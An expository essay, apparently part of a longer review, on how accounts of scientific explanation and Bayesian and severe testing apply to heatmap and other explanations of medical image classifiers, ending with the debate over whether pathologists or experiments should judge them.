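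These remarks are a reason not to use plausibility as a test. A pathologist may find it natural that a network would rely on tumour tissue, but that is no evidence that it did. Likewise, a map can puzzle every pathologist without having failed a test.

Hempel and Oppenheim are similarly cautious about motives. They allow an action to be explained by a motive conjectured afterwards only if there is a way to test for the motive and general laws connect it with the action. People often describe networks as if they had motives, saying that the network "was looking for" irregular nuclei. Without the same support, that description only restates the label.

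Hempel also distinguishes asking why something is the case from asking why anyone should believe it. A pathologist who asks why an image has the label "cancer" could mean either. A heatmap with red over a real tumour helps with the second question, because it shows where to look for grounds for the diagnosis. It helps even if the network never used that area, but then it does not explain the network's answer.

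### Prediction and just so stories

For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction have the same logical form. They differ only in whether someone derives the description of the phenomenon before or after learning that it is true, so an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had thought of it in time.

The philosopher Michael Scriven objected in 1962. One of his examples, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can predict a storm when cows lie down in their fields, although the cows do not explain the storm. Sylvain Bromberger added that one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model helps one guess the prediction without explaining it.

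Scriven also denied that every explanation could have been a prediction. He had evolutionary biology in mind, where researchers explain the history of a species even though they could not have predicted it. He also gave the example of paresis, a form of paralysis with mental decline. It develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never develop it. Syphilis explains a patient's paresis even though no doctor could have predicted it.

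Heather Douglas proposed a weaker link in 2009. According to Boge and Mosig, she requires only that an explanation make testable predictions available, not that it be a prediction itself, and she calls an explanation "scientifically suspect" if it makes none available. The explanation of paresis passes, because it implies that people who have never had syphilis will not develop the condition. On this account, testability is a condition for being scientific and not part of the definition of an explanation. A failed prediction counts against the explanation, and anyone competent to make the observation can discover the failure. Boge and Mosig adopt this condition for hypotheses based on XAI.

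The hypothesis that the red areas mark tumour easily meets Douglas's condition, since it predicts what a stain will show. The condition may be too easy to meet. "The network relies on something in the red area, and that area contains tumour" can also be tested with the stain, but finding tumour there would not show what the network relies on. The prediction has to depend on the explanatory part of the hypothesis. Boge and Mosig therefore ask for predictions that rival explanations do not share, an idea they take from Jonah Schupbach's Bayesian account.

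The "just so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised show what can happen without such predictions. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, in which, for example, the leopard gets its spots so that it can hide in the forest. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that a trait may persist only because it never did enough harm for selection to remove it, or may be a by-product. Their example of a by-product was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that form where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

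Some explanations by adaptation do make risky predictions. Boge and Mosig cite successful tests that Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober discuss. These tests concerned optimality models, which predict the form a trait should take if selection has made it as useful as possible. Philosophers still dispute whether such a success also supports the general assumption that traits are adaptations.

Heatmaps can also have spandrels, features that are by-products of how something is made. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among the pixels, so when the output is positive, some pixels must receive positive scores. An area may be red only because the method had to assign those scores somewhere. A pathologist asked what the area means will probably find something in the tissue to mention, since tissue is full of detail. Each such explanation may be testable, but the assumption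 that every red area has a medical meaning is as hard to refute as the assumption that every trait of an organism has a use.

### Statistical relevance, causal processes and unification

Wesley Salmon gave up the idea that an explanation is an argument. In his statistical-relevance model, which he published around 1970, an explanation is a collection of the factors that make a difference to the probability of an event. Within a class A, factor C is relevant to B if

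P(B | A ∧ C) ≠ P(B | A)

This account allows untreated syphilis to explain paresis, because syphilis raises the probability of paresis even though that probability stays low. It also excludes irrelevant premises that Hempel's conditions allow. Salmon's example was a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. This outcome follows from the law that nobody who takes the pills regularly becomes pregnant, but the pills make no difference to whether a man becomes pregnant.

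A factor can lose its relevance once another is known. D "screens off" C from B if

P(B | A ∧ C ∧ D) = P(B | A ∧ D)

Suppose a laboratory examines 1,000 areas of tissue and finds tumour in 300. The heatmap marks 200 of the areas red, and 140 of those contain tumour. The rate is 70% in red areas and 30% overall, so redness is relevant to tumour. A pathologist then notices that all the red areas are darkly stained. Another 50 areas are dark but not red, and 35 of them contain tumour, which is also 70%. Once we know whether an area is dark, learning whether it is red does not change the probability that it contains tumour.

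Salmon did not need a separate testability condition, since claims about frequencies are empirical. Counting can show that a factor is irrelevant, though only with some margin of error. The pathologist in the example refuted the explanation without knowing how the heatmap works, but needed knowledge of tissue to think of sorting the areas by stain.

Salmon later decided that statistics were only the first stage of an explanation. In his 1984 causal account, an explanation also has to trace the physical processes and interactions that led to the event. A causal process can carry a mark. For example, if someone puts a red filter in the beam of a rotating searchlight, the light stays red all the way to the wall. The spot moving along the wall is not a causal process, because colouring it at one point does not change its colour further along.

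For the tissue classifier, the causal process runs from the cells through the stain, the scanner and the pixels to the network's output. Testability is not a separate part of this definition either, but a break anywhere in the process refutes the claim that the tumour led to the label. A pathologist can check the stain, an engineer the scanner and a method expert the network. The heatmap is outside this process, because marking it does not change the label, while marking the image may. A weakness of the causal account is that tracing the process does not show whether the tumour or a speck of dust on the slide made the difference, since the network processes the pixels of both.

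Philip Kitcher, building on work by Michael Friedman, argued that explaining means unifying. Scientists explain a fact by deriving it with a pattern of argument that they also use for many other facts, as Newton's followers did for planets, tides and falling stones. The best set of patterns yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. Kitcher saw that a single pattern could cover everything: "God wants it to be so; whatever God wants is so; therefore it is so." He excluded it by requiring patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must restrict what one can derive with them.

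This stringency rules out some explanations that other accounts would reject as untestable, but testability is not part of Kitcher's definition. An explanation can fail because one of its premises is false or because a rival unifies more. The hypothesis "the network relies on tumour" does not explain the positive scores for immune cells in Hägele and colleagues' melanoma study. "The network relies on dark, crowded nuclei" might explain the scores for both tumour and immune cells, and if it also explained the network's mistakes on inflamed skin, Kitcher would have reason to prefer it. A pathologist can contribute many of the facts, but judging which hypothesis unifies more requires an overview of both the tissue and the network's behaviour. The account also puts surprising discoveries at a disadvantage. If a network had found a sign of cancer unconnected with anything pathologists believe,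 a hypothesis about that sign would unify very little at first.

### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions. Räz illustrates this with "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", one answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", the answer might be that there was also pie but Adam was watching his diet. In van Fraassen's terms, a question has a topic (Adam ate the apple), a contrast class (the alternatives, such as Adam eating the pie) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer.

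A true answer can therefore fail because it is irrelevant. Suppose a dermatologist asks why the network labelled an image "melanoma" and not "harmless mole", and the heatmap is red over a cluster of pigment cells. The network may have relied on that cluster, but moles also consist of pigment cells, so this does not explain why it produced one label rather than the other. Räz adds that people may want contrasts between models or data sets as well as between inputs. Someone might ask why this version of the network outputs "cancer" when last year's version did not, and one heatmap cannot explain that difference.

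Van Fraassen's definition does not require an explanation to be testable. Whether an answer is true and whether it favours the topic over the alternatives depend on evidence, but the person asking decides which alternatives matter. This gives domain experts an authority they lack on the other accounts. The dermatologist can reject an answer as irrelevant without knowing anything about the explanation method. However, this shows only that the heatmap fails to explain what the dermatologist wanted to know, and the hypothesis about what the network relies on may still be true.

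Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. On his account, if someone chooses astrological influence as the relation, the position of the planets explains the date of President Kennedy's death. Räz thinks explanations should depend on their audience to some extent but also warns against making them purely subjective. A pathologist may choose the question, but if she can also count whatever looks reasonable to her as relevant, no answer she finds reasonable can fail the test.

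### Theories of a black-box model

Van Fraassen also proposed constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. Scientists can accept such a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI* (2025), Müller, Toborek and colleagues tried to build such a theory for a classifier whose reasoning they treat as unobservable. They turned empirical adequacy into three criteria. The theory must agree with every observation so far, predict new outputs well enough for the user's purposes, and be revisable by an algorithm when a new observation contradicts it.

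Their algorithm, CoBoT, describes the classifier f by a set of boxes. For each input x, an existing explanation method selects the features I(x) that it rates as most important. Each box belongs to one set of features S, gives a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ for each of them, and has a label c. It amounts to the claim

if I(x) = S and aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = c

For the tissue classifier, a box labelled "cancer" might cover images with an average nucleus area of 60 to 90 square micrometres and 10 to 20 glands per square millimetre. If an image inside these limits receives the label "cancer-free", the box is wrong. CoBoT then deletes the box, puts each of its stored observations into a tiny box of its own, and merges neighbouring boxes with the same label as long as no two boxes for the same features overlap.

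Each box is falsifiable, and anyone who can measure nuclei, count glands and run the classifier could find an image that refutes it. But its claim applies only when the explanation method selects those two features. If the method selects the darkness of the stain for the new image, a different set of boxes applies and the image does not refute the old box. Müller and colleagues accept overlaps between boxes for different features because, they argue, the classifier was then using different information. That is true only if the explanation method is faithful, so a domain expert who finds an apparent counterexample still has to rely on the method to learn whether it counts. No single image can refute the whole procedure either, since it is designed to accommodate contradictions. Its success on new images is the better test, because a theory that needs constant revision will predict badly.

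When two theories are equally adequate, constructive empiricism allows the user to prefer the more useful one. For example, CoBoT lets users limit the number of features in a box. A pathologist could reasonably ask for short rules about nuclei and glands, but preferring such rules is not evidence that the network uses them. Empirical adequacy here also concerns only the classifier's outputs, so a perfect theory of a network that mistakes scanner artefacts for cancer would predict those mistakes.

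### Interventions on images and patients

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) holds that X explains Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* gives a similar rough condition for chance events. For example, somebody places a radioactive source near a cat, an atom decays, and the cat dies. Placing the source explains the death, even if the death was unlikely, provided that both events happened, the cat would have lived without the source, and the source has some chance of leading to death on other occasions.

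In Woodward's account, explanations are testable almost by definition, because each one implies what an experiment would show. But he does not require that anyone be able to perform the experiment. For example, the moon explains the tides even though nobody can move the moon to check.

The claim "The network relies on the red area" is easy to test this way, as long as the edit to the image qualifies as an intervention. Covering the area with a patch does not qualify if the network also responds to the patch.

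Counterfactual explanations fit Woodward's account well, since they describe a change that would have led to a different label. Such an explanation is easy to check as a claim about the network, by running the network on the altered image. The method has usually done this already while searching for the image, so repeating it adds little. The claim that this is the smallest change that would alter the label is riskier, because finding a smaller one would refute it.

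The corresponding claim about the world is that the tissue would not have been cancerous if it had looked like the altered image. In their 2024 paper, Boge and Mosig explain that this is testable in theory. Somebody would alter the real object to match the image and see whether its disease status changed. They consider such experiments severely restricted in practice, and for medical images simply impossible. It is not hard to see why:

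- The tissue on a slide is dead. Even if a technician could reshape its nuclei, the patient it came from would still have cancer.
- In a living patient, no treatment changes the look of one group of cells and nothing else. A drug that shrank the nuclei might also kill the cells, so it would not be an intervention in Woodward's sense.
- The altered image shows how the tissue should look, not which biological change would make it look that way. Several different changes might do so.
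- Nobody can change a patient's age or background, and Boge and Mosig add that it is generally impossible to alter one genetic or metabolic factor alone.

It would be unethical to run the reverse experiment and make healthy tissue cancerous. Some computer scientists therefore restrict counterfactuals to changes a person could really make, an approach called algorithmic recourse. This may suit a loan applicant who can pay off a debt, but Boge and Mosig think it remains to be seen where it will work in practice. Chemists are often better placed than pathologists to test a counterfactual explanation. If the explanation is that a molecule would not be toxic without a certain group of atoms, a laboratory can sometimes make the molecule without that group and test it.

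Causal diagrams offer another way around an impossible intervention. In the example that Boge and Mosig take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, researchers want to know whether smoking causes lung cancer but cannot order people to smoke. They can measure tar deposits in the lungs, which lie between the two. If s stands for smoking, t for the amount of tar and c for cancer, then

P(c | do(s)) = Σₜ P(t | s) · Σₛ′ P(c | s′, t) · P(s′)

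The left side is the probability of cancer if someone made a person smoke, and s′ runs over smoking and not smoking. Everything on the right comes from observation alone. The formula holds only if smoking affects cancer entirely through tar and if no hidden factor that influences smoking or cancer also influences tar directly. A lung specialist may have reason to doubt these assumptions, and can then dispute the result without knowing the formula's derivation.

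Boge and Mosig imagine a network that produces one heatmap for tumour and another for tar. If both maps show something, one can hypothesise that smoking caused the cancer. A chemical analysis that found no tar would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Finding tar would be much weaker evidence for it, since smokers also get cancers that smoking did not cause. Existing counterfactual methods rarely allow even this kind of test. Boge and Mosig cite a review by Chou and colleagues, which found that published methods fall short of a formal theory of causality and may give users a biased or mistaken idea of causes.

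### How a mechanism could work and how it does work

Many philosophers of biology hold that explaining something means describing the mechanism behind it. In an influential definition from 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. A how-possibly explanation describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, but only a how-actually explanation, which describes the parts that do produce it, fully explains it.

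The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig tell in both papers, shows the difference. The naval surgeon James Lind found in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, but nobody knew why. Many doctors credited the acid, a possible mechanism. But West Indian limes, which are at least as acidic, worked less well, as did lemon juice that had been boiled or stored in copper. These failures continued for more than a century, until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s and later researchers worked out its role in making collagen, a protein that holds tissue together. Heat and copper destroy the vitamin, and limes contain less of it.

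A good predictive model may leave the mechanism unknown. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes, solved a problem that had been open for half a century, but its predictions do not show how a protein folds. Boge and Mosig cite evidence that the network learned some of the physics involved. If researchers could extract that knowledge, they could narrow down the possible folding mechanisms, but they would still need other evidence to identify the real one.

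Someone might explain the tumour heatmap as follows. Cancer cells often have large, dark nuclei. Early layers of the network detect dark spots, later layers combine them into clusters, and the output rises with the number of clusters. If this claims only that a network could work this way, it is a how-possibly explanation and hard to refute, because one would have to show that no network could. It is much easier to refute as a how-actually explanation, which claims that this network does work this way. A method expert could find the parts of the network that supposedly detect dark spots, switch them off and see whether the label changes. A pathologist could not do this alone, but could supply images of healthy cells with dark nuclei, which the network should mislabel if the explanation is right. If the proposed mechanism is in the tissue, such as a mutation that enlarges the nuclei, a pathologist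 can test it in the laboratory without the network.

The mechanists' definition doesn't explicitly mention testability, but it requires real parts and activities, so critics know what to look for. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen say that one advantage of the mechanist view is that scientists can explain with diagrams as well as sentences. A heatmap by itself still doesn't count as a mechanistic explanation, because it shows places in the image rather than parts of the network and what they do.

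### The accounts compared

The table applies each account to the same claim, that the network labelled an image "cancer" because of tumour in the red area.

| Account | What an explanation is | Is testability part of the definition? | What would refute the claim | Who could show this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | A derivation from true laws and conditions | Yes, though it follows from the other conditions | No tumour in the red area, or an image that breaks the supposed law | A pathologist, running the network on new slides |
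| Douglas | An account that makes testable predictions available | No, but it is a condition for being scientific | The failure of a prediction that depends on the claim | Anyone competent to make the observation |
| Salmon, statistical relevance | A collection of factors that change a probability | Not separately, but claims about frequencies are empirical | Counts in which tumour makes no difference to the label, or another factor screens it off | A pathologist with help from a statistician |
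| Salmon, causal processes | A description of the processes that led to the event | Not separately | A break between the tumour and the label | A pathologist, engineer or method expert, depending on where the break is |
| Kitcher | A derivation by a pattern that covers many facts | No, but patterns must be stringent | A false premise, or a rival that covers more with less | Someone with an overview of both tissue and network |
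| Van Fraassen | An answer to a why-question | No | Evidence that the answer is false, or that it does not favour "cancer" over the alternative | The person asking can reject it as irrelevant; showing it false takes a test |
| Müller and colleagues | An answer drawn from an empirically adequate theory of the classifier | Yes, through agreement with past and new outputs | New images that the theory labels wrongly | Anyone who can run the classifier and the explanation method |
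| Woodward | A statement of what would change under an intervention | Nearly, but the experiment may be impossible to perform | The label stays the same when only the tumour changes | Anyone who can edit the image suitably and run the network |
| Mechanists | A description of the parts and activities that produce the result | Not explicitly | A supposed part is missing or makes no difference | A method expert for the network, a laboratory for the tissue |

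## Bayesian and severe testing of rival explanations

Boge and Mosig (2025) replace falsification with gradual confirmation because they object to Popper's arbitrary thresholds. They keep Douglas's demand for testable predictions but allow an explanation to make a result only very probable. A failed prediction then lowers confidence in the explanation without proving it false.

Their approach is Bayesian. A probability here is the confidence a rational person would have in a statement, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising it when new evidence E comes in:

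P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of a hypothesis H, before considering the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its posterior probability, after considering it. The evidence confirms H if the posterior is higher than the prior. Boge and Mosig want a hypothesis to lose support when a rival explains the evidence better, and they follow Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* to work out how this happens.

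### Measuring explanatory power

In one ordinary sense, a hypothesis explains a fact well if the fact would be much less surprising were the hypothesis true. A geologist may accept a prehistoric earthquake as the explanation of some bent layers of rock because such an earthquake would make the bends less surprising. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, turned this idea into a number:

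power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | ¬E)]

where ¬E means that E did not occur. The number is 1 if H guarantees E, −1 if H rules E out, and 0 if H makes no difference to E. Schupbach and Sprenger derived the formula from conditions they thought any such measure should meet. For example, adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis should not change its power. "The network relies on tumour and the laboratory bought its scanner in March" should explain a stain exactly as well as "the network relies on tumour".

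The formula does not show whether H explains E. Cows lying down make a storm less surprising, so they would score well even though they don't explain it. Schupbach and Sprenger therefore apply the formula only to hypotheses that people already accept as possible explanations.

Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, object that the measure also ranks real explanations badly. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. They think "someone threw a ball, which hit the window at 65 miles per hour" explains more than "a ball hit the window at 65 miles per hour", because it traces the damage further back. But once we know about the impact, learning about the throw makes the breakage no less surprising, so the longer explanation never scores higher. For the tissue classifier, adding that a tumour had enlarged the nuclei would never improve the score of "the network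 responded to large nuclei", although a pathologist may care most about the tumour.

Schupbach and Sprenger can reply that they only claim to capture one sense of explanatory power. The objection also matters less for testing, because Roche and Sober ask which explanation is more illuminating, not which is more probable. A test between rivals only requires knowing which of them made the result more expected. Schupbach adds that his results about such tests also hold for several other measures.

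### Brownian motion and scurvy

In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed under his microscope that pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* kept moving in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then considered whether the grains' unusual size and cylindrical shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved as well. To test whether a vital force in organic matter was responsible, he ground up minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and that dust moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and still saw the motion. In 1905, Albert Einstein explained it by the movement of molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin later cited the whole series of experiments in support.

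Philosophers call this practice robustness analysis. Scientists seek support for a hypothesis by detecting the same result with different methods. Schupbach argues that Brown's experiments were valuable because each ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. A common view, by contrast, is that the methods must be independent, so that an error in one makes errors in the others no more or less likely. If three independent methods each give a wrong result one time in ten, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. But Brown's experiments shared the water and most of the procedure, so a fault in one would probably have affected the next.

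To state his conditions, let B be the past evidence (pollen moves), H the hypothesis about molecules, H′ the hypothesis about a vital force, and E the new result (mineral dust moves). E eliminates H′ in favour of H if:

- Both hypotheses explain the past evidence: power(B, H) > 0 and power(B, H′) > 0.
- The hypotheses compete. Either they cannot both be true, so P(H ∧ H′) = 0, or H has no power left over B once we accept H′, so power(B, H | H′) ≤ 0.
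- Given B, H strongly explains E and H′ strongly explains its absence: power(E, H | B) ≈ 1 and power(¬E, H′ | B) ≈ 1.
- Somebody runs the test and observes E.

This case is an example of the second kind of competition, since molecules and vital forces could both exist. Once either accounts for the motion, we have no reason to infer the other from it. Schupbach proves that under these conditions P(E | H ∧ B) is close to 1 and P(E | H′ ∧ B) is close to 0. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of H′ then falls almost to zero.

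Boge and Mosig read the history of scurvy in the same way. "The juice of any citrus fruit cures scurvy" and "a particular substance in fresh lemons cures scurvy" both explained James Lind's results. The failure of boiled lemon juice counted against the first hypothesis and fitted the second. But even after the British navy began issuing lemons daily in 1797, people took such failures as a reason to doubt the remedy itself. The evidence was available long before anyone identified the vitamin that explained it.

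### A worked example with tumour and bright pixels

Boge and Mosig apply this to a heatmap that highlights part of a tissue image. The network may rely on tumour (H) or on bright pixels that happen to be there (H′). E is the laboratory result that the highlighted region stains as tumour.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that H and H′ are the only possibilities and that each has a prior of 0.5. Suppose also that P(E | H) = 0.9 and P(E | H′) = 0.1. This means that tumour and bright pixels are mostly in different places on these slides; otherwise both hypotheses would predict the same stain. Then:

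P(E) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5

P(H | E) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

P(H | ¬E) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

power(E, H) = (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

This calculation takes for granted that the map is faithful. Suppose instead that it is faithful only with probability 0.6, and that otherwise the red region stains as tumour half the time, whatever the network relies on. Then:

P(E | H) = 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.74

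P(E | H′) = 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.26

With equal priors, the probability of H now rises only to 0.74, and its power is (0.74 − 0.26) / (0.74 + 0.26) = 0.48. The bright-pixel hypothesis still has a probability of 0.26, so the stain has not ruled it out.

If f is the probability that the map is faithful, the posterior of H in this example is 0.5 + 0.4f and the power is 0.8f. A pathologist who cannot judge the map does not know f. Even if she is certain that the region contains tumour, she can say only that the probability of H, the claim about the network, lies between 0.5 and 0.9. To say more, she needs an estimate of f from someone who has tested the explanation method. Without one, she should limit her conclusion to what the red areas contain.

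Whether staining more slides helps depends on how often an unfaithful map would hit tumour anyway. If it does so only half the time, it will soon mark healthy tissue, revealing that it is unfaithful. But an unfaithful map might also hit tumour 90% of the time, perhaps because the method tends to highlight any crowded, dark area. In that case, if the map is faithful either on every slide or on none, and f is still 0.6, the probability of H can never rise above about 0.71, however many red regions turn out to be tumour.

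The same arithmetic makes the Duhem problem a question of degree. In the earlier example, the map hits tumour half the time when it is unfaithful. If the stain finds no tumour, a pathologist who was 90% sure that the network relies on tumour and 60% sure that the map is faithful should lower these figures to 76% and 35%, so she mostly blames the map. A method expert who was undecided about whether the network relies on tumour, but 95% sure that the map is faithful, should stay 95% sure of the map and become only 12% sure that the network relies on tumour. Both reason correctly, and they disagree because they started with different priors.

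### When a second heatmap adds support

Making a second map with a different method may not settle whether the first is faithful. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Brownian motion but finds it much harder to apply to results from models. A person's weight explains the reading on a bathroom scale only if we also assume that the scale is working. Likewise, "the network relies on tumour" explains why the map is red over tumour only if we also assume that the map is faithful. Agreement between two maps therefore supports H in Schupbach's way only if both could be faithful.

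Harris imagines a detective questioning people who have all agreed to give the same answer, whether or not they saw the murder. After the first answer, the rest are worthless. If two heatmap methods process the network's gradients in nearly the same way, the second may likewise add no evidence. In another case, at most one person can have seen the murder, so no two people can both be reliable witnesses and Schupbach's conditions cannot hold. But if several of them name the same suspect without having colluded, the detective should still become more confident. Methods with incompatible assumptions could support a hypothesis in this way even if only one of them can be faithful. Schupbach's conditions are therefore only one way for agreement to count as evidence.

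### Mayo's severe testing and Watson's use of it

The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed an approach to testing that does not need priors. In her view, a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. She counts passing such a test as positive evidence for the claim, whereas Popper held that it shows only that the claim has not yet failed. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that explanations of models should meet Mayo's standard because they make causal claims, which scientists ordinarily test using methods with known error rates.

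Watson states the standard for a claim H₀ and an alternative H₁. Let d(x) measure how far the data x disagree with H₀, and let the test reject H₀ once d(x) reaches a cut-off c. H₀ passes severely if:

- d(x) < c, so the test does not reject it;
- had H₁ been true, d would have reached c with a probability of at least 1 − β.

Here β is the risk of passing H₀ when H₁ is true. The risk of rejecting H₀ when it is true is α.

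For example, the laboratory described earlier stains one red area from each of 20 patients to test whether red areas contain tumour 90% of the time (H₀). Suppose the rival hypothesis (H₁) is that they do so only half the time. If the laboratory passes H₀ when at least 15 areas contain tumour, α is the same 1.1% as before and β is about 2.1%. If H₁ were true, H₀ would fail about 98% of the time, so a pass is good evidence against H₁.

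It is weaker evidence that the network relies on tumour. An unfaithful map that also marks tumour 90% of the time will pass in nearly 99% of trials, whatever the network relies on. So even if all 20 areas contain tumour, the claim about the network has not passed a severe test. The Bayesian example has the same problem, but here the pathologist can recognise it without estimating f. She can ask a method expert how a map could be wrong about the network and still mark tumour. If there is a plausible way, staining tissue will not expose the error.

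Watson complains that the most popular tools, such as LIME and the Shapley-based SHAP, do not report error rates. LIME's straight-line formula holds only near one input, but "near" can be defined in many ways. In an example Watson takes from Wachter and colleagues, the same feature gets a positive, negative or zero weight for the same prediction, depending on the width of the neighbourhood the formula has to fit. A user who sees a single weight has no warning of this. Watson suggests showing how the weight and its margin of error change with the width of the neighbourhood, and giving up the straight-line explanation if they change a lot.

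Correlated features cause a similar problem. If all the men in a drug trial took the drug and none of the women did, nobody can tell from the results whether sex or treatment caused a difference in outcomes. People can also exploit this ambiguity. Watson cites researchers who used data on criminal reoffending to build a deliberately racist classifier that passed fairness audits with both LIME and SHAP. Reporting error rates would make it harder to present an uncertain explanation as a firm one, though it would not stop this kind of deception.

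Some methods do better. The developers of LIME later introduced "anchors", simple rules that fix the model's answer near a given input with at least a stated probability. Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), presents a test of whether a feature still helps to predict the outcome once the other features are known. Watson tried the test on simulated data, where the right answer was known, and so could count both false alarms and missed effects. But tests of this kind have a mathematical limit. Unless the tester assumes something about the data, no test that keeps false alarms at 5% in all circumstances can guarantee detecting a real effect more than 5% of the time. Watson replies that many such tests perform well on real data, and that testers can state their assumptions and often test those too.

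### Priors, unconsidered rivals and error rates

Someone has to supply the priors in a Bayesian test, and those in the worked example were made up. The usual reply is that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. If the map is known to be faithful, each positive stain multiplies the odds of H against H′ by nine. One such stain raises a sceptic's probability for H from 10% to 50%, and three raise it to about 99%. Watson refers to general theorems of this kind, but also to a result that, for any body of evidence, some priors would leave two people arbitrarily far apart. The additional evidence also has to be of the right kind, because further stains never settle an argument about f if unfaithful maps hit tumour as often as faithful ones.

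Unconsidered rivals are harder to deal with because nobody knows what they predict. Schupbach reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, C, that neither H nor H′ is true. Suppose that, on the past evidence, H has a probability of 0.3, H′ 0.5 and C 0.2. A new result that H predicted with certainty then eliminates H′. If C made the result only 50% likely, H rises to 0.75. If C also made it certain, both double, H to 0.6 and C to 0.4. Eliminating one rival may therefore support the unconsidered ones as much as it supports H. When Brown ruled out vital forces, the correct explanation was still in the catch-all and stayed there for almost 80 years.

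Severe testing doesn't avoid this problem, since an error rate is always the rate of some specified error. A defender can reply that passing a test is evidence only against the errors the test could have exposed. This is reasonable, but it makes the list of possible errors very important. A pathologist may think of inflamed tissue or uneven staining, while a method expert may think of faults in the map, and each would probably miss some errors that the other would list.

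Critics can also call the choice of error rates arbitrary, as they do with Popper's thresholds. In the test with 20 patients, raising the pass mark from 15 to 17 would cut the chance of passing a map that hits tumour only half the time from 2.1% to 0.13%. But a map that hits tumour 90% of the time would then fail in 13% of trials instead of 1.1%. Watson answers that tolerable error rates should depend on the context and purpose of the test, and that thoughtless use of a cut-off is the fault of the user, not the standard. Bayesians face a similar choice, because someone must decide whether a probability of 0.74 is high enough to act on. Pathologists are well placed to help with that decision even if they cannot calculate the probability, because they know how a wrong decision would affect patients.

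## Whether the expert or the experiment should decide

Pathologists can help test an explanation by judging whether a heatmap makes sense, or by helping to find out whether a particular claim about it is true. Some researchers make the expert's assessment central to what counts as a good explanation, while others think only an experiment should decide.

### Causability and the case for expert assessment

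Andreas Holzinger, a researcher in human-centred AI, and his colleagues coined the term "causability" for the degree to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, including Holzinger, 2023) compares causability, which measures how well an explanation works for the person who receives it, with usability, which measures how well people can work with a program. Under the definition, the expert must reach a specified level of understanding effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context.

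One example from Plass and colleagues is a program that measures Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Pathologists report the percentage of tumour nuclei that stain for it. Plass and colleagues want the program to mark every nucleus it has counted as positive, so that a pathologist can click on the wrong ones and correct them. Expert inspection works well here because the marks are steps in the calculation. If the program has marked an immune cell as a tumour cell, that error makes its percentage wrong. A heatmap is different because the network did not use it to reach its answer.

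The argument for making expert assessment central can be put like this:

1. An explanation is supposed to help a particular person understand a result and act on it.
2. Whether it does so depends on what that person already knows and has to decide.
3. Domain experts are better judges of this than the people who built the method.
4. Therefore, domain experts should judge whether an explanation is good.

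The premises are reasonable, but they support the conclusion only if "good" means "useful to the expert", because a pathologist can be satisfied with a false explanation. One could argue that causability requires understanding, which a false explanation can't provide, but then the pathologist's satisfaction can't establish that the explanation has causability.

Innani and colleagues adopt the term "causability" and suggest ways to measure it. Pathologists could rate how well explanations agree with known features of tissue, or researchers could compare the highlighted regions with those that experts have outlined. One of their examples is a model that predicts survival with glioblastoma, a brain tumour. An explanation that highlights a certain pattern of dead tissue has high causability because pathologists know this pattern as a sign of a poor outcome, whereas one that highlights the edge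 of the slide has none, even if it is faithful to the model.

This is narrower than Holzinger's definition. Pathologists may learn more about causes from an explanation that surprises them than from a familiar one, but they will give the surprising one a lower rating for agreement. Besides these ratings, Innani and colleagues require evidence that changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and they want researchers to stop judging heatmaps by whether they look reasonable.

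### The case against expert-centrism

Boge and Mosig, in their 2024 paper, object to what they call "expert-centrism". Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Modern medicine rests on science, so explanations of medical AI should not have to meet a much weaker standard.
2. In science, an explanation must have testable consequences, and expert judgement is not the final arbiter of its quality.
3. In current practice, experts typically judge the explanations.
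4. Therefore, current practice falls short of the scientific standard.

Boge and Mosig think researchers can respond either by giving up on explaining these models or by looking for explanations whose quality does not depend on an expert's verdict. They choose the second option and adopt Schuhmacher and colleagues' requirement of a testable hypothesis about the physical sample.

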